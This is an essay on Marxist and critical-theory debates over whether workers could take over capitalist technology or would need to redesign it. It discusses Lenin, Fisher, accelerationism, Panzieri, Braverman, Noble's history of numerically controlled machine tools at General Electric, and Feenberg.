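### Lenin on the banks and the stopwatch

Shortly before the Bolsheviks seized power in the autumn of 1917, Lenin wrote *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?* to answer opponents who said that his party could not run a country. He replied that capitalism had already built much of the necessary apparatus in the big banks, which kept records of payments across the whole economy. He argued that a single state bank with a branch in every district and factory could use the same methods to track what the country produced and where it went. *We Still Have a World to Win*, an essay on Fisher in the journal *Mediations*,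 notes that Lenin called this bookkeeping the "skeleton" of a socialist system, which workers could take over "ready-made" and make democratic.

Lenin wanted to take over only part of what capitalism had built. In *The State and Revolution*, written a few weeks earlier, he followed Marx in arguing that workers must smash the old state's army, police and bureaucracy. He treated banks differently because he thought capitalism had reduced accounting to recording, checking and simple arithmetic, which any literate person could do. *We Still Have a World to Win* cites *The State and Revolution* when it proposes turning the capitalist state to new ends, but Lenin wanted to break up the existing state machine and build another.

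Lenin's plan for the banks overlooked much of what a bank does. A bank's ledgers record transactions, such as a mill's payment for ten tonnes of coal. But the bank also decides which mills get loans for new machines, based on expected profit. A society that abolished private profit could keep the ledgers, but it would need another way to choose between the mills.

Scientific management, the system of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915), was a harder case. Taylor's assistants timed each movement of a job with a stopwatch, eliminated the movements they thought wasteful, and gave workers exact instructions and a target rate. A planning office took over decisions that skilled workers had once made themselves. Lenin described the system in 1913 as a scientific way of sweating workers, and a year later as the enslavement of man by the machine. In April 1918, with Russian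 industry close to collapse, he urged the Soviet government to teach it, test it and adapt it to its own ends. He called it a combination of refined capitalist brutality and great scientific achievements in the study of work. The reversal was not entirely abrupt, since he had also written in 1914 that Taylor was unwittingly preparing methods for workers' committees to use.

Cohen's test helps to identify what Lenin wanted to keep. If a study shows that bricklayers waste half their movements, that is a material fact, and a cooperative could use it to shorten the working day. The manager's right to impose a new rate is social, because it is a power over other people. In practice the two are hard to separate, because Taylor's method works by moving knowledge of the job from the workers to the planners. A socialist factory that adopted the whole method would give its planners the same advantage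 over the workers as in a capitalist one. Soviet factories did go on to set timed quotas and piece rates.

Capitalism also offered kinds of management other than Taylor's. MacKenzie draws on the economist Andrew Friedman, who contrasted Taylor's close supervision with "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers status and some freedom to win their loyalty. Since firms can make profits with either, Lenin could have borrowed a method other than Taylor's.

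### Jameson on Walmart

Jameson took up Lenin's line of thought in "Utopia as Replication", a 2009 essay on the American supermarket chain Walmart. He did not dispute the usual criticisms. According to *We Still Have a World to Win*, he argued that Walmart's power to hold down prices makes life affordable for the poorest Americans and is also "the very source of their poverty", because it helped destroy American industry. He called this "dialectical ambivalence", meaning that the same feature is both a harm and a sign of something better. The company had solved a problem that any planned economy would face, which is how to get an enormous range of goods to millions of people cheaply.

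*We Still Have a World to Win* extends the argument to Amazon, whose warehouses and delivery network form a global planned system. It suggests that a nationalised or internationalised Amazon could be the skeleton of a socialist economy, much as Lenin expected the banks to be.

Jameson offered his essay as an exercise in imagination rather than a policy, so some practical objections do not apply to it. But as a guide to what people could take over, it leaves out the main difficulty. Walmart's prices are low partly because of good logistics and partly because of low wages and pressure on suppliers. New owners could keep the logistics, but if they also raised wages and paid suppliers more, prices would rise by an amount that depends on how much each factor contributes to keeping them low. Jameson himself wrote that the benefit and the harm have the same source, so he could hardly assume that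 they would be easy to separate.

### Fisher and the protesters' iPhones

In 2011, members of the Occupy movement camped outside St Paul's Cathedral in London to protest against inequality and the power of finance. Louise Mensch, then a Conservative member of parliament, mocked them on the BBC comedy quiz *Have I Got News for You* for buying coffee at Starbucks and tweeting on iPhones. RealClearBooks' *The Ghosts of Mark Fisher* (2021) quotes her as saying, "You can't be against capitalism and then take everything that it provides."

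This argument is logically weak, since a peasant who ate bread from the lord's mill could still object to the lord. Fisher nevertheless thought the jibe deserved a serious answer, because he heard a stronger claim in it. In *Postcapitalist Desire* (2020), the edited transcripts of his last lectures at Goldsmiths in London, he explained that Mensch was accusing the protesters of something deeper than hypocrisy, by implying that they did not really want what they said they wanted. They might disapprove of capitalism on ethical grounds, but they desired its products, and on this view capitalism would win in the end.

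Fisher traced the idea to two commercials from the 1980s. In Ridley Scott's advertisement for the Apple Macintosh, a woman in bright sportswear throws a hammer at a giant screen in front of rows of grey, obedient men. The advertisement used Cold War imagery to attack the computer company IBM, merging Soviet communism and an older corporate capitalism into one dreary enemy. In a British advertisement for Levi's, a man smuggles a pair of jeans into a Soviet Union shown in black and white. Fisher argued that both commercials presented desire as something only capitalism could satisfy.

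Fisher first replied to Mensch at length in the essay "Post-Capitalist Desire" (2012). He thought the left had often scolded people for wanting consumer goods, which he called "anti-libidinal dampening". He wanted a "counterlibido" instead, a rival set of attractions. His example was Starbucks, which fills its tables even though its shops have the generic uniformity that critics had always complained communism would bring. He suggested that people go there for a shared space that is neither home nor work, and that the chain was profiting from a "thwarted desire for communism".

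This argument has force even for readers who reject the word "communism". If customers mainly want somewhere warm to sit among other people, a public library or a café run by its staff might supply it just as well. But they may also go for the coffee, the toilets or the wireless internet. Fisher offered no evidence about their motives, and almost any popular business would fit his description. His reply to Mensch does not depend on this interpretation, because he needed to show only that wanting a product is different from wanting the system that currently sells it.

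### From Terminator to Avatar

Fisher's interest in taking over capitalist technology owed a good deal to Nick Land, who had taught him in the 1990s but opposed the idea. Land held that technology and capital formed a single process that nobody could steer. Fisher accepted Land's view that there was no going back to an older and simpler life, but rejected his enthusiasm for capital.

In *Post-Apocalypse Now*, a talk given in London, Fisher (2009) used the film *Terminator Salvation* to criticise Land. The film is set after machines have devastated the Earth and hunted down most of the population, and Fisher observed that hardly anyone in it buys or sells anything. He saw this as capital's fantasy about itself, a world of limitless production with no humans to hold it back. The fantasy is odd because capital needs people to exploit and people to buy its products. He ended by asking what an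 "anti-organic anti-capitalism" might look like, meaning one that did not appeal to nature or village life.

Fisher developed the question in *Terminator vs Avatar*, an essay in the anthology *#Accelerate* (2014). In James Cameron's *Avatar*, forest-dwellers on a distant moon defeat a mining company from Earth. He pointed out that audiences could enjoy this dream of living close to nature only because of advanced film technology that no forest-dweller could produce. He thought many left-wing academics were in a similar position. This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Fisher mocked their "papers about antagonism, then all off to the pub afterwards", and admired Land for at least taking his own theory seriously.

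The essay also includes his boldest statement on the subject, that "Marxism is nothing if it is not accelerationist". Accelerationists hold that people should push the technological forces released by capitalism further, either to leave capitalism behind or to let it continue unchecked. Fisher wanted to leave it behind. His argument that capitalism was now slowing those forces down applies Marx's idea of fetters to culture instead of the factory. Electronic Beats' *Heatsick Recommends Urbanomic’s #ACCELERATE Reader* summarises his point by reversing Bill Gates's promise of business at the speed of thought, saying that capitalism delivered "thought at the speed of business".

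Fisher's evidence came mainly from music. In the *e-flux* essay *A social and psychic revolution of almost inconceivable magnitude*, Fisher (2013) claimed that everything on the most up-to-date radio station could have been broadcast in the 1990s. He later extended this claim to science and technology, drawing on an essay by the anthropologist David Graeber. That extension is hard to defend now, because private companies have since developed large language models at great speed, which is open to other criticisms but is not stagnation. A defender of Fisher would have to argue instead that capitalism develops the wrong technologies, a different complaint that Fisher also made.

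### What Fisher would keep

The lectures opened on 7 November 2016, two months before Fisher's death. He asked his students whether it was possible to retain "some of the libidinal, technological infrastructure of capital" and still move beyond capital. He hoped to keep only some of this infrastructure, including certain pleasures as well as machines. He liked the term "postcapitalism" because it describes something that develops out of the present. People could start from what they already enjoyed instead of having to picture a world with nothing familiar in it. This also answered Jameson's worry that utopia looks like pure loss.

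One of Fisher's students said "postcapitalism" sounded like a theory rather than a political system, and another said it did not specify what to build or what to refuse. Fisher largely agreed. He had also told them that the word implied a victory over capitalism. Torpedo the Ark's *Notes on Mark Fisher's Postcapitalist Desire* (2026) objects that the prefix does not imply this, since postmodernism did not defeat modernism.

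Fisher then qualified his reply to Mensch. People who own iPhones can want postcapitalism, he said, "although I don't think we'd want iPhones in postcapitalism". He had given his reasons that June in a talk at a conference in Weimar, published after his death as *Designer Communism* (2023). There he proposed the slogan "Washing machines are more important than smartphones". He argued that many of us would feel at least partly relieved if our phones stopped working for a few days, but that nobody feels relieved when a washing machine breaks and they have to wash everything by hand. When his own smartphone broke, he replaced it with an old Nokia. He concluded that smartphones were less machines for communicating than "engines of compulsion".

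The test separates what people value in a device from what keeps them using it. It works less well for people whose wages, bank accounts or immigration papers depend on a phone, because they would feel no relief at losing it. But this supports part of Fisher's case, since people can need a device without liking what it does to their day. Fisher also objects to the phone's design. If it encourages compulsive use, new owners would have to change it before taking it over, which moves Fisher some way towards the critics who want to redesign capitalist technology.

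Fisher called the outlook that makes such choices hard to discuss "communicative capitalist realism", combining his own term with the political theorist Jodi Dean's "communicative capitalism". In his account, people first reduce "technology" to digital technology, and then reduce digital technology to devices for communicating. Anyone who resists the spread of these devices into every part of life is then dismissed as a dinosaur who is "against technological progress". Marx had made almost the same complaint about economists who claimed that critics of the factory owners were opposed to machinery. Fisher replied that the two reductions hide a huge range of things technology could do that are neither digital nor communicative.

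The talk also indicates what Fisher wanted instead of capitalism. He took inspiration from Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, a book about the years when the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, in which a fictional Nikita Khrushchev looks forward to a society that people design and manage deliberately. Fisher called the real Soviet experiment "massively misconceived" and said he was not apologising for it, but he liked the idea of choosing which things to make. He thought capitalism used up scarce materials on novelties that nobody bought, such as alligator slippers, and left people short of time. He saw shopping-mall food halls as miserable versions of the communal dining rooms that early Soviet planners had imagined.

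Fisher's talk gives a criterion for sorting technologies but does not explain who would apply it or how. A planning office that ranked washing machines above smartphones might satisfy Fisher but anger people who prefer smartphones, and the Soviet planners he mentioned were not known for asking people what they wanted.

### Left accelerationism and its critic

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned the idea of a takeover into a political programme in *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (May 2013), and Fisher read a long passage from it to his students. Srnicek and Williams thought the protest movements that followed the 2008 financial crisis had failed because of "folk politics", a preference for local action, small groups and decisions without leaders. Because capitalism is abstract and global, they argued, a neighbourhood assembly cannot deal with it. They wanted a left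 "at ease with a modernity of abstraction, complexity, globality, and technology".

In their manifesto, Srnicek and Williams treat existing infrastructure as a springboard to postcapitalism. They concede that much of the present system of production, finance and logistics favours capitalist relations, so they did not believe that changing its owners would be enough, but they argue that people can reprogram it. They quote Lenin's remark that socialism is inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering.

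Their later book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), made more definite demands, including full automation, a shorter working week, and a basic income large enough to live on. Fisher went through these in the same lecture, and his explanation of how they fit together is a modern version of Marx's argument about spinning machines. Under present arrangements, automation throws people out of work and weakens those who still have jobs. With a shorter week and a basic income, the same machines would relieve people of drudgery, and employers would have to pay more for boring work because nobody would need to accept it. A student asked whether a basic income would simply push up prices. "God, I don't know anything about economics, really," Fisher replied, and moved on to how the proposal might change people's ideas about work. The question needed an answer, because a basic income would not free anybody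 from bad jobs if prices rose faster than it did.

Benjamin Noys, a British literary theorist, is the most persistent critic of this programme. He coined the term "accelerationism" in its current sense in 2010, as a criticism. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, quotes his description of accelerationists as "those who think we haven't gone fast enough". Fisher, Srnicek and Williams later adopted the label. Noys then traced the idea's earlier history, including a communist version, in *Malign Velocities* (2014).

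In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to a new edition, Noys (2025) explains why he thinks left-wing accelerationism faded. He accepts that it was right to question the fear of technology on parts of the left. But he argues that it never examined technology critically, and replaced that fear with a love of technology that was "largely just an inversion". Noys compares it to Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and machines, and some of whose members turned to fascism. He thinks both treated technology as a mythic force when they should have studied it as a social reality, and so neglected the control of technology, or "what used to be called the control of the means of production".

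He adds that the right-wing versions have lasted longer. Some violent far-right groups use "accelerationism" to mean speeding up social conflict. In the technology industry, supporters of "effective accelerationism" have kept the enthusiasm for machines but do not want to change who owns them. They want companies to develop artificial intelligence with as little regulation as possible.

Noys's criticism applies well to *Terminator vs Avatar*, where Fisher wrote about technology mostly as an atmosphere and drew his examples from films. It is less fair to *Designer Communism*, where he compared particular machines and wanted to discard some of them, or to Srnicek and Williams, who at least raised the question of who would reprogram the system. But none of them said much about how workers or citizens would gain control of the technology, which was the part of the problem that Marx and Lenin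 had focused on most. Noys thinks recent debates about large language models have made it pressing again. Anyone taking over such a model would need the data centres it runs on and the engineers who maintain it, as well as a copy of the model.

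## The view that capitalist technology must be redesigned: Panzieri, Noble and Feenberg

Marx left it unclear whether capital shapes the design of machines or only the way employers use them. The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri, the historian David Noble and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg all thought it shapes both. If they are right, workers who took over a factory would inherit the old owners' priorities, which are built into the controls on each machine and the way the plant divides the work. The workers would then have to redesign much of what they had taken over.

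Showing that a machine suits employers doesn't prove that their interests shaped its design, because it might be the only design that works. Better evidence would be a case in which engineers had two workable designs and employers chose the one that gave them more control. Panzieri never offered such a case, but Noble spent years studying one.

### From the weaver's cottage to the mill

Marx distinguished between hiring people who keep their old methods (formal subsumption) and reorganising the work itself (real subsumption). This distinction helps to explain why a takeover might become harder over time. A cottage weaver whose loom belongs to a merchant still decides when to start and how fast to work, so the merchant can get more cloth mainly by getting her to work longer. If he went bankrupt and she bought back the loom, she could carry on the next day as an independent weaver.

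Suppose instead that the merchant builds a mill where one engine drives two hundred power looms. The engine sets the pace, and the weaver watches four looms and ties broken threads. Mechanics adjust the looms, and an office decides what each loom will make. The merchant can now get more cloth per hour. If he went bankrupt, the weaver could not take her share of the mill home. She and the other workers could run it only together, and they would start with looms that left them little to decide.

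Marx thought this large-scale, cooperative form of work prepared the way for common ownership. Panzieri agreed that it made common ownership possible, but denied that technical progress was leading to it.

### Panzieri against the "objectivists"

Panzieri (1921–64) sat on the central committee of the Italian Socialist Party in the 1950s, fell out with its leaders and moved to Turin, the home of the carmaker Fiat. There he helped found the journal *Quaderni Rossi* ("Red Notebooks"). According to an essay in Viewpoint Magazine, he combined a rereading of Marx with "co-research", which meant studying the city's large factories by talking directly with their workers. His essay *The capitalist use of machinery* appeared in the first issue of *Quaderni Rossi* in 1961.

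His opponents were other Marxists, many of them close to the trade unions, whom he called "objectivists". They held that modern production had a rationality of its own, which capitalism merely distorted. They thought the splitting of jobs into tiny fragments was a passing phase, and that automation would soon recombine them into varied and responsible work. One of them, Silvio Leonardi, even saw a benefit in Methods-Time Measurement, a system that assigns a standard time to each small movement in a job, because technicians had to study working methods to use it. The objectivists concluded that the unions should welcome the new techniques and correct their abuses.

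Panzieri replied that these techniques were not neutral even without the abuses, because "capital has determined technological development". A large factory does need somebody to coordinate thousands of tasks, but under capitalism workers receive that coordination as an order from the employer. Engineers who improve the coordination also extend the employer's authority. The two are hard to tell apart because the order looks like a technical requirement, so a worker who objects to the speed of a line seems to be disputing a calculation.

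This also undermined many socialists' view of planning. They expected it to replace the anarchy of markets, so they saw a closely planned firm as a step towards socialism. Panzieri pointed out that big companies already planned in great detail, including how to control their workers. Lenin's hope of using the banks and Taylor's stopwatch studies looks much riskier on this view. Panzieri thought that the despotic side of factory organisation had survived in the Soviet Union without private owners. He considered it less secure there, however, because officials who owned nothing had to justify their power by appealing to the workers.

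Panzieri thought workers had the most leverage in the most advanced factories, because in a tightly integrated plant one group that departs from the schedule can disrupt everything that depends on it. He wanted them to use that leverage to demand control over production itself. Higher wages would not be enough, because workers could become better paid and more dependent on capital at the same time, which Marx had compared to wearing golden chains. Schemes that gave employees more information or let them take part in small decisions would not be enough either, because Panzieri expected firms to use them to calm discontent.

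Panzieri's argument usefully corrects the idea that a more efficient factory must be more rational for everybody in it, but it proves less than he wanted. He relied heavily on quotations from *Capital* and did not identify any machine that workers would have to rebuild. He even called for a "socialist use of machines", which sounds close to Marx's own view that the problem is how employers use them. His theory is also difficult to test, because it treats duller work under a new technique as evidence of the employer's despotism and more interesting work as evidence of the employer's skill at integrating workers into the system.

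### Braverman on the loss of skill

Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith, gave the argument a more definite form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the fact that an employer who hires someone for a day buys time, not a fixed amount of work. A skilled worker who alone knows how to do the job can decide how much work the employer gets. Managers therefore try to separate planning the work from doing it, as Taylor did. This also saves money, because the firm pays skilled wages only for the few tasks that still need skill. Braverman argued that machines let managers take this separation much further than Taylor's instruction cards had, leaving a small group of planners and a mass of people with routine jobs. This became known as the deskilling thesis, and the automatic machine tool was one of his examples.

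In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), Noble objected that Braverman tended to infer what happened in factories from what managers intended. Noble studied both what managers intended and what happened, first in this essay and then in his book *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011).

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools cut metal into precise shapes. A lathe spins the metal against a cutter, and a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the metal. In the 1940s a machinist controlled both with handles and levers, judging how deep and how fast to cut partly by sight, sound and touch. This control also let machinists hold back output, for example when they expected managers to cut the pay for each piece if work sped up.

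A car factory could install an automatic machine that made the same part all year. But most metalworking shops produced small batches of many different parts, so they needed an automatic machine they could quickly switch from one job to the next. Storing the machine's movements on a tape made this possible, because the shop could change the tape for each job. Getting the movements onto the tape was the hard part, and engineers found two quite different ways to do it.

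In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand. As he worked, sensors turned the movement along each axis into electrical signals, and a recorder stored them on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back drove motors that repeated the movements and cut an identical part. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, began work on such a system in 1946 and demonstrated it in 1947. It could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-copying machines then on the market.

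With numerical control, nobody needed to make the first part by hand. A programmer took the engineering drawing, described the shape mathematically, calculated the path the cutter should follow, and broke it into hundreds or thousands of small steps. Punched holes in a paper tape represented the steps as numbers, and the controls turned these into electrical pulses. If each pulse moved the machine a thousandth of an inch, a diagonal cut 3 inches along and 4 inches across would take 3,000 pulses on one axis and 4,000 on the other, with the two kept in step. The programmer had to approximate a curve with many short straight cuts.

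Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards specified a pattern thread by thread, and record-playback to the player pianos that reproduced a particular pianist's performance. Both ways of controlling machine tools would have reduced the number of skilled machinists a firm needed, since one good tape could run many machines. But record-playback still needed a machinist to make the tape for each new part, while numerical control moved that job to an office.

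### Who paid

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea of numerical control to the US Air Force in 1949. He subcontracted most of the research to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952. Industry showed little interest, and Giddings and Lewis was the only machine-tool builder to put its own money into the technology in these early years.

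The Air Force then created a market for numerical control. In 1955 its officials changed a programme for stockpiling machine tools to buy numerically controlled machines instead of ones that followed a template. The Air Force ordered 63 new machines, paid to convert 42 old ones, installed them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. In his 1979 essay, Noble puts military spending on the technology between 1949 and 1959 at $62 million or more. Record-playback had no such backing. Holmes recalled that his team had spent heavily on the early stages and had no money left to finish the system, and in about 1950 General Electric moved him to other work.

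The Air Force's requirements also favoured large firms. The Air Force pushed the industry to adopt a single programming language, APT, which could describe movements along as many as five axes but needed big computers and programmers with mathematical training. Aircraft companies could afford these because the government covered their costs, but most small machine shops could not, and firms without APT could lose the chance of military work.

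This history complicates any simple account of capitalism, because private companies were slow to invest on their own in the technology that supposedly served their interests, and a government department preparing for war bought it for them.

### Why managers preferred numerical control

Noble thinks managers were nevertheless glad to have it, and not only for cutting metal. Early in 1946 a strike led by a union with many machinists among its officers had closed all of General Electric's plants and forced the company to concede a large pay rise. Its vice-president Lemuel Boulware concluded that employees had come to believe they were in charge, and that this must never happen again. The record-playback project began the same year. The engineers had read "Machines Without Men", an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, and they did not mention their work to the union.

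When they demonstrated the system, one machinery engineer objected, "Do what I say, not what I do." He partly meant that a recording could never be better than the machinist who made it, but General Electric's staff also understood him to mean that the machine should obey managers and not workers. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial customers' uses of the company's equipment, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, while numerical control gave that power to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, an engineer who had helped invent record-playback, remembered that managers liked being able to write down what they wanted in an office without having to argue.

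These statements are unusually frank, and they came from people who had taken part in the decisions. But they were recollections, some three decades old, and Noble could not check them against the Air Force's files, which had been destroyed before he began his research. Better evidence comes from Britain, where a consultant to the Trades Union Congress surveyed automatic machine tools in 1968. He found that machinists had kept both their usual pay and control of the work only where firms used record-playback or another manual way of setting the program. Managers therefore had some reason for expecting numerical control to weaken the machinists' position.

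Noble gave another argument in an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984). He cited a study of automation in metalworking which found that wages for direct labour made up about 10 per cent of production costs, while 80 per cent of engineering effort went into reducing them. He took this as a sign that engineers wanted something other than savings. He may be right, but the figures would also fit if engineers focused on labour because it was the cost they knew how to reduce.

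### What happened on the shop floor

The results fell short of the plan at General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. Managers believed the tape now contained the skill, so they set the pay of people who ran numerically controlled lathes two grades below that of people on ordinary lathes. The operators disagreed. Tools wore down, rough castings varied in size, and new tapes were full of mistakes, so somebody still had to watch the cut and intervene. In January 1965, after a shorter walkout the previous autumn, the plant's entire workforce went on strike for four weeks and won the higher rate.

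The machines kept performing badly. Managers wanted the tape to control them 80 per cent of the time and suspected operators of slowing them down. Operators did slow them down, sometimes to control the pace and sometimes to avoid ruining the part. Some stopped using their judgement altogether. "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," they said. The section with the most sophisticated equipment ended up with the plant's highest scrap rate and lowest productivity.

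In 1968 the company tried the opposite approach. The Pilot Program began with seven machines and twenty-one operators, who worked without a foreman, scheduled their own jobs, helped to correct tapes and received a 10 per cent bonus. Noble reports that morale rose and that absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap fell. The union then asked to extend the scheme to other parts of the plant, but the company refused. By 1975 it was winding the scheme down and had brought back supervision. According to Noble, output and quality then got worse again.

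Noble concluded that firms will give up profit to keep power over their workers. A Los Angeles Times reviewer later wrote that, in Noble's view, managers would accept even a less efficient machine to keep control. The Pilot Program is weaker support for this than it first appears, because the company said that extending the bonus would cost too much, and Noble wrote only that he believed the scheme had paid for itself. The episode supports his criticism of Braverman much better, because managers bought a machine to depend less on skilled workers and found that they still could not run it properly without them.

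### Objections to Noble's account

Noble's own work contains some of the strongest objections. He grants that the Air Force wanted parts that neither a machinist nor a recording of a machinist could have produced. A wing panel for a fast jet might need a cutter that moves in three directions while tilting in two more, and nobody can turn five handles at once in exact proportion. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and on the clamps and guides that hold each part in place. Record-playback copied any error in a template, and it compounded the inaccuracies of its motors and sensors because it used them both to record and to play back. The demonstration model contained about two hundred electronic valves and could not yet play a recording back faster than the machinist had made it.

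These reasons explain a good deal but not everything, because only 5 of the 105 machines the Air Force ordered had five axes. The other hundred had three, and General Electric's engineers believed their system could handle three, although they had demonstrated it only on a lathe that used two. Nobody knows how well record-playback would have worked on those jobs after ten years and $62 million of development.

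B. Kuttner, the president of a company that made computer systems for tool-and-die shops, raised a different objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He argued that Noble had generalised from the aerospace industry. Most firms in the tool-and-die trade had fewer than fifty employees, and they had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of between 50 and 2,000 parts. In these shops, an experienced machinist usually did both the programming and the cutting. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling", because the machinist now planned the whole operation before touching the metal.

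The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book in the same magazine, replied that it was "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated". He admired the history but not the implication that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill. He also doubted Kuttner's claim that job shops owned about 90 per cent of the machines. According to a 1983 survey, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of numerically controlled tools and 60 per cent of all machine tools. Numerical control was therefore no more concentrated in big plants than metalworking in general, and the share of the smallest shops was growing. Numerical control had been designed around the needs of the Air Force, but by 1983 it had become useful to people with quite different needs.

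Fallows's criticism applies more to some of Noble's sweeping remarks about domination than to his account of Lynn, where the attempt at deskilling largely failed. Later evidence also supports a mixed verdict. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares industries that were more and less exposed to computer-controlled machine tools between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries increased output per worker and employed fewer production workers, but union members escaped the job losses. Managers in those decades clearly had an economic reason to buy the machines. The paper does not show that they had one in 1955, when the machines were expensive and unreliable, and it cannot show what a mature record-playback system would have achieved.

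Even so, the case shows that machine tools could be automated in more than one way, and that technical merit alone did not decide between them. The people who chose wanted complex aircraft parts, and many also wanted to rely less on machinists. The method they chose then received a decade of public money while the other received almost none, so its later lead is poor evidence that it was always the better idea.

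The case offers less support for the claim that new owners must redesign the machine. By the late 1970s, numerically controlled tools had small computers attached, so an operator could correct a program at the machine. At Lynn, managers often locked these controls. Noble also visited a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway, which had similar equipment and about as many employees as Lynn. Operators there routinely rewrote programs to make them safer or more convenient, and one programmer told Noble he did not mind because "the operator knows best".

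State ownership alone does not explain the difference. Norwegian law gave unions a right to information, and the metalworkers' union had hired computer scientists in 1971 to explain the new systems to its members. The factory also had a "data shop steward", whose job was to examine every new system for features that might, for example, let managers measure individual workers' performance. The machinists at Kongsberg needed the power to keep their machines unlocked more than they needed a different kind of machine. Noble came close to saying this in a preface written in 2010, where he argued that alternative designs last only if relations between the people involved have already changed.

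### Marcuse's new technology and Habermas's reply

Before Noble compared two ways of cutting metal, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) had asked whether technology as a whole could be different. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that modern science treats nature as material to predict and control, and that this attitude makes it easier to treat people in the same way. He thought the attitude had developed in a particular kind of society and need not be permanent. In his view, a free society might develop a new science and technology that would aim to reduce suffering and struggle, and would treat nature as having possibilities of its own, which people could help develop.

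Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher in the same German tradition of critical theory, replied to Marcuse in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He argued that if technology is a "project" at all, it belongs to the human species as a whole, and no later society could replace it with another. People have to work to stay alive, and they make tools that take over what their bodies would otherwise do. Hammers and wheels assist the hands and legs, engines replace muscle, instruments extend the senses, and computers take over some of the work of the brain. Habermas saw no alternative to this as long as human beings have bodies like ours and live by their labour. Marcuse wanted people to treat nature as a partner, but Habermas objected that partnership depends on communication, which nature is not capable of.

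For Habermas, the danger was applying technical reasoning where it does not belong. Engineers can calculate how many cars a new road will carry, but the people of a town should decide through discussion whether to have the road, because the answer depends on how they want to live. When experts present the forecast as if it decided the matter, they take a political choice away from the public. Habermas therefore wanted to protect public debate and leave technology to its own standards.

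The sociologist Ben Agger sided with Marcuse in 1976, arguing that Habermas's rejection of a new science led away from Marx to mere political reform. Even if it did, that wouldn't make Habermas wrong. He was right that bridge builders in any society have to predict what will hold a bridge up. But his argument is too general to settle disputes about particular designs. Record-playback and numerical control both relieve the human hand of work, so both belong to the single human project he describes, and that project doesn't explain why General Electric preferred one to the other.

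### Feenberg's technical code

Feenberg, who had studied with Marcuse, does not ask for a new physics, and he accepts that a design must work. But he thinks several designs will usually work, so technical requirements narrow the choice without settling it. The people in a position to decide then choose among them according to their own priorities, which become part of the product.

He took support for this from sociologists of technology, especially Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. A review of one of Feenberg's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains their idea of "interpretive flexibility": a new device usually appears in competing versions, which mean different things to different groups. Pinch and Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older riders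 saw only the danger. The air-filled tyre first appealed to people who wanted less vibration, then to racers when it turned out to be faster. After the low "safety" bicycle had won, it came to look like the obvious design everyone had been working towards. This approach, known as the social construction of technology, describes how one version wins but explains less about why some groups are so much better placed to win than others. Feenberg wanted to explain that too.

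Feenberg calls the result the "technical code", meaning social choices that have turned into standard design rules and now look purely technical. *Subversive Rationalization* (1992) illustrates this with child labour. When reformers in nineteenth-century Britain tried to remove children from factories and shorten the working day, opponents in Parliament warned that industry could not survive the reforms. On the figures of the time, child labour was cheap and ending it would raise costs. Parliament passed the laws anyway. Factories reorganised the work, and children went to school instead, later entering employment with skills that the designers of new machines came to take for granted. A moral demand that once seemed to conflict with efficiency is now part of how people define an efficient factory, and engineers no longer consider how much they could save by employing children.

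This is a good answer to anyone who treats today's costs as unchangeable, because every calculation of efficiency takes some things as fixed, and politics can change what those are. But Feenberg picked a reform that turned out to be affordable, and others may not be. The example also does not show that technology must be redesigned before capitalism can end. British factories stopped employing young children and remained capitalist, which suggests that this practice was never essential to either the machines or the system.

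His other main example is the Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that the French telephone service began giving to its customers free in the early 1980s. Officials saw it as a way of bringing France into the information age, and expected people to use it to look up telephone numbers, check train times and read the news. Users soon discovered that they could also send one another messages, and anonymous chat, much of it flirtatious, became one of the network's most popular uses. Feenberg argues, in the 1992 essay and again in his book *Alternative Modernity* (1995), that ordinary people turned a device for distributing information into a medium for talking to each other.

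The users did this without owning the network, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a technology before its ownership changes. But their version succeeded partly because it was profitable. The telephone service charged for the time people spent on it, and private companies made a good deal of money from chat. Machinists at Lynn who wanted to write their own programs could not count on the same commercial support, because what they wanted would have reduced their managers' authority.

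Feenberg explains cases like theirs by arguing that managers prefer designs that let them make the next decision without consulting anyone, and that each such design makes it easier to impose another. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later statement of his theory, he follows Marx in describing the capitalist as the dominant actor in technology, but one who acts under pressure from market competitors and the resistance of workers rather than out of personal malice. That fits General Electric fairly well, with one large exception. The company sold machine controls in a market that the Air Force had created, so the usual pressure to keep costs down was weak for some years.

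In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg writes that the technical systems controlled by corporate and military leaders and professional bodies give them more say over daily life than all government institutions combined. He wants the people who live and work with these systems to help design them. Unions, patients' groups and environmental campaigns have sometimes managed this, and he thinks a socialist society would have to make it normal.

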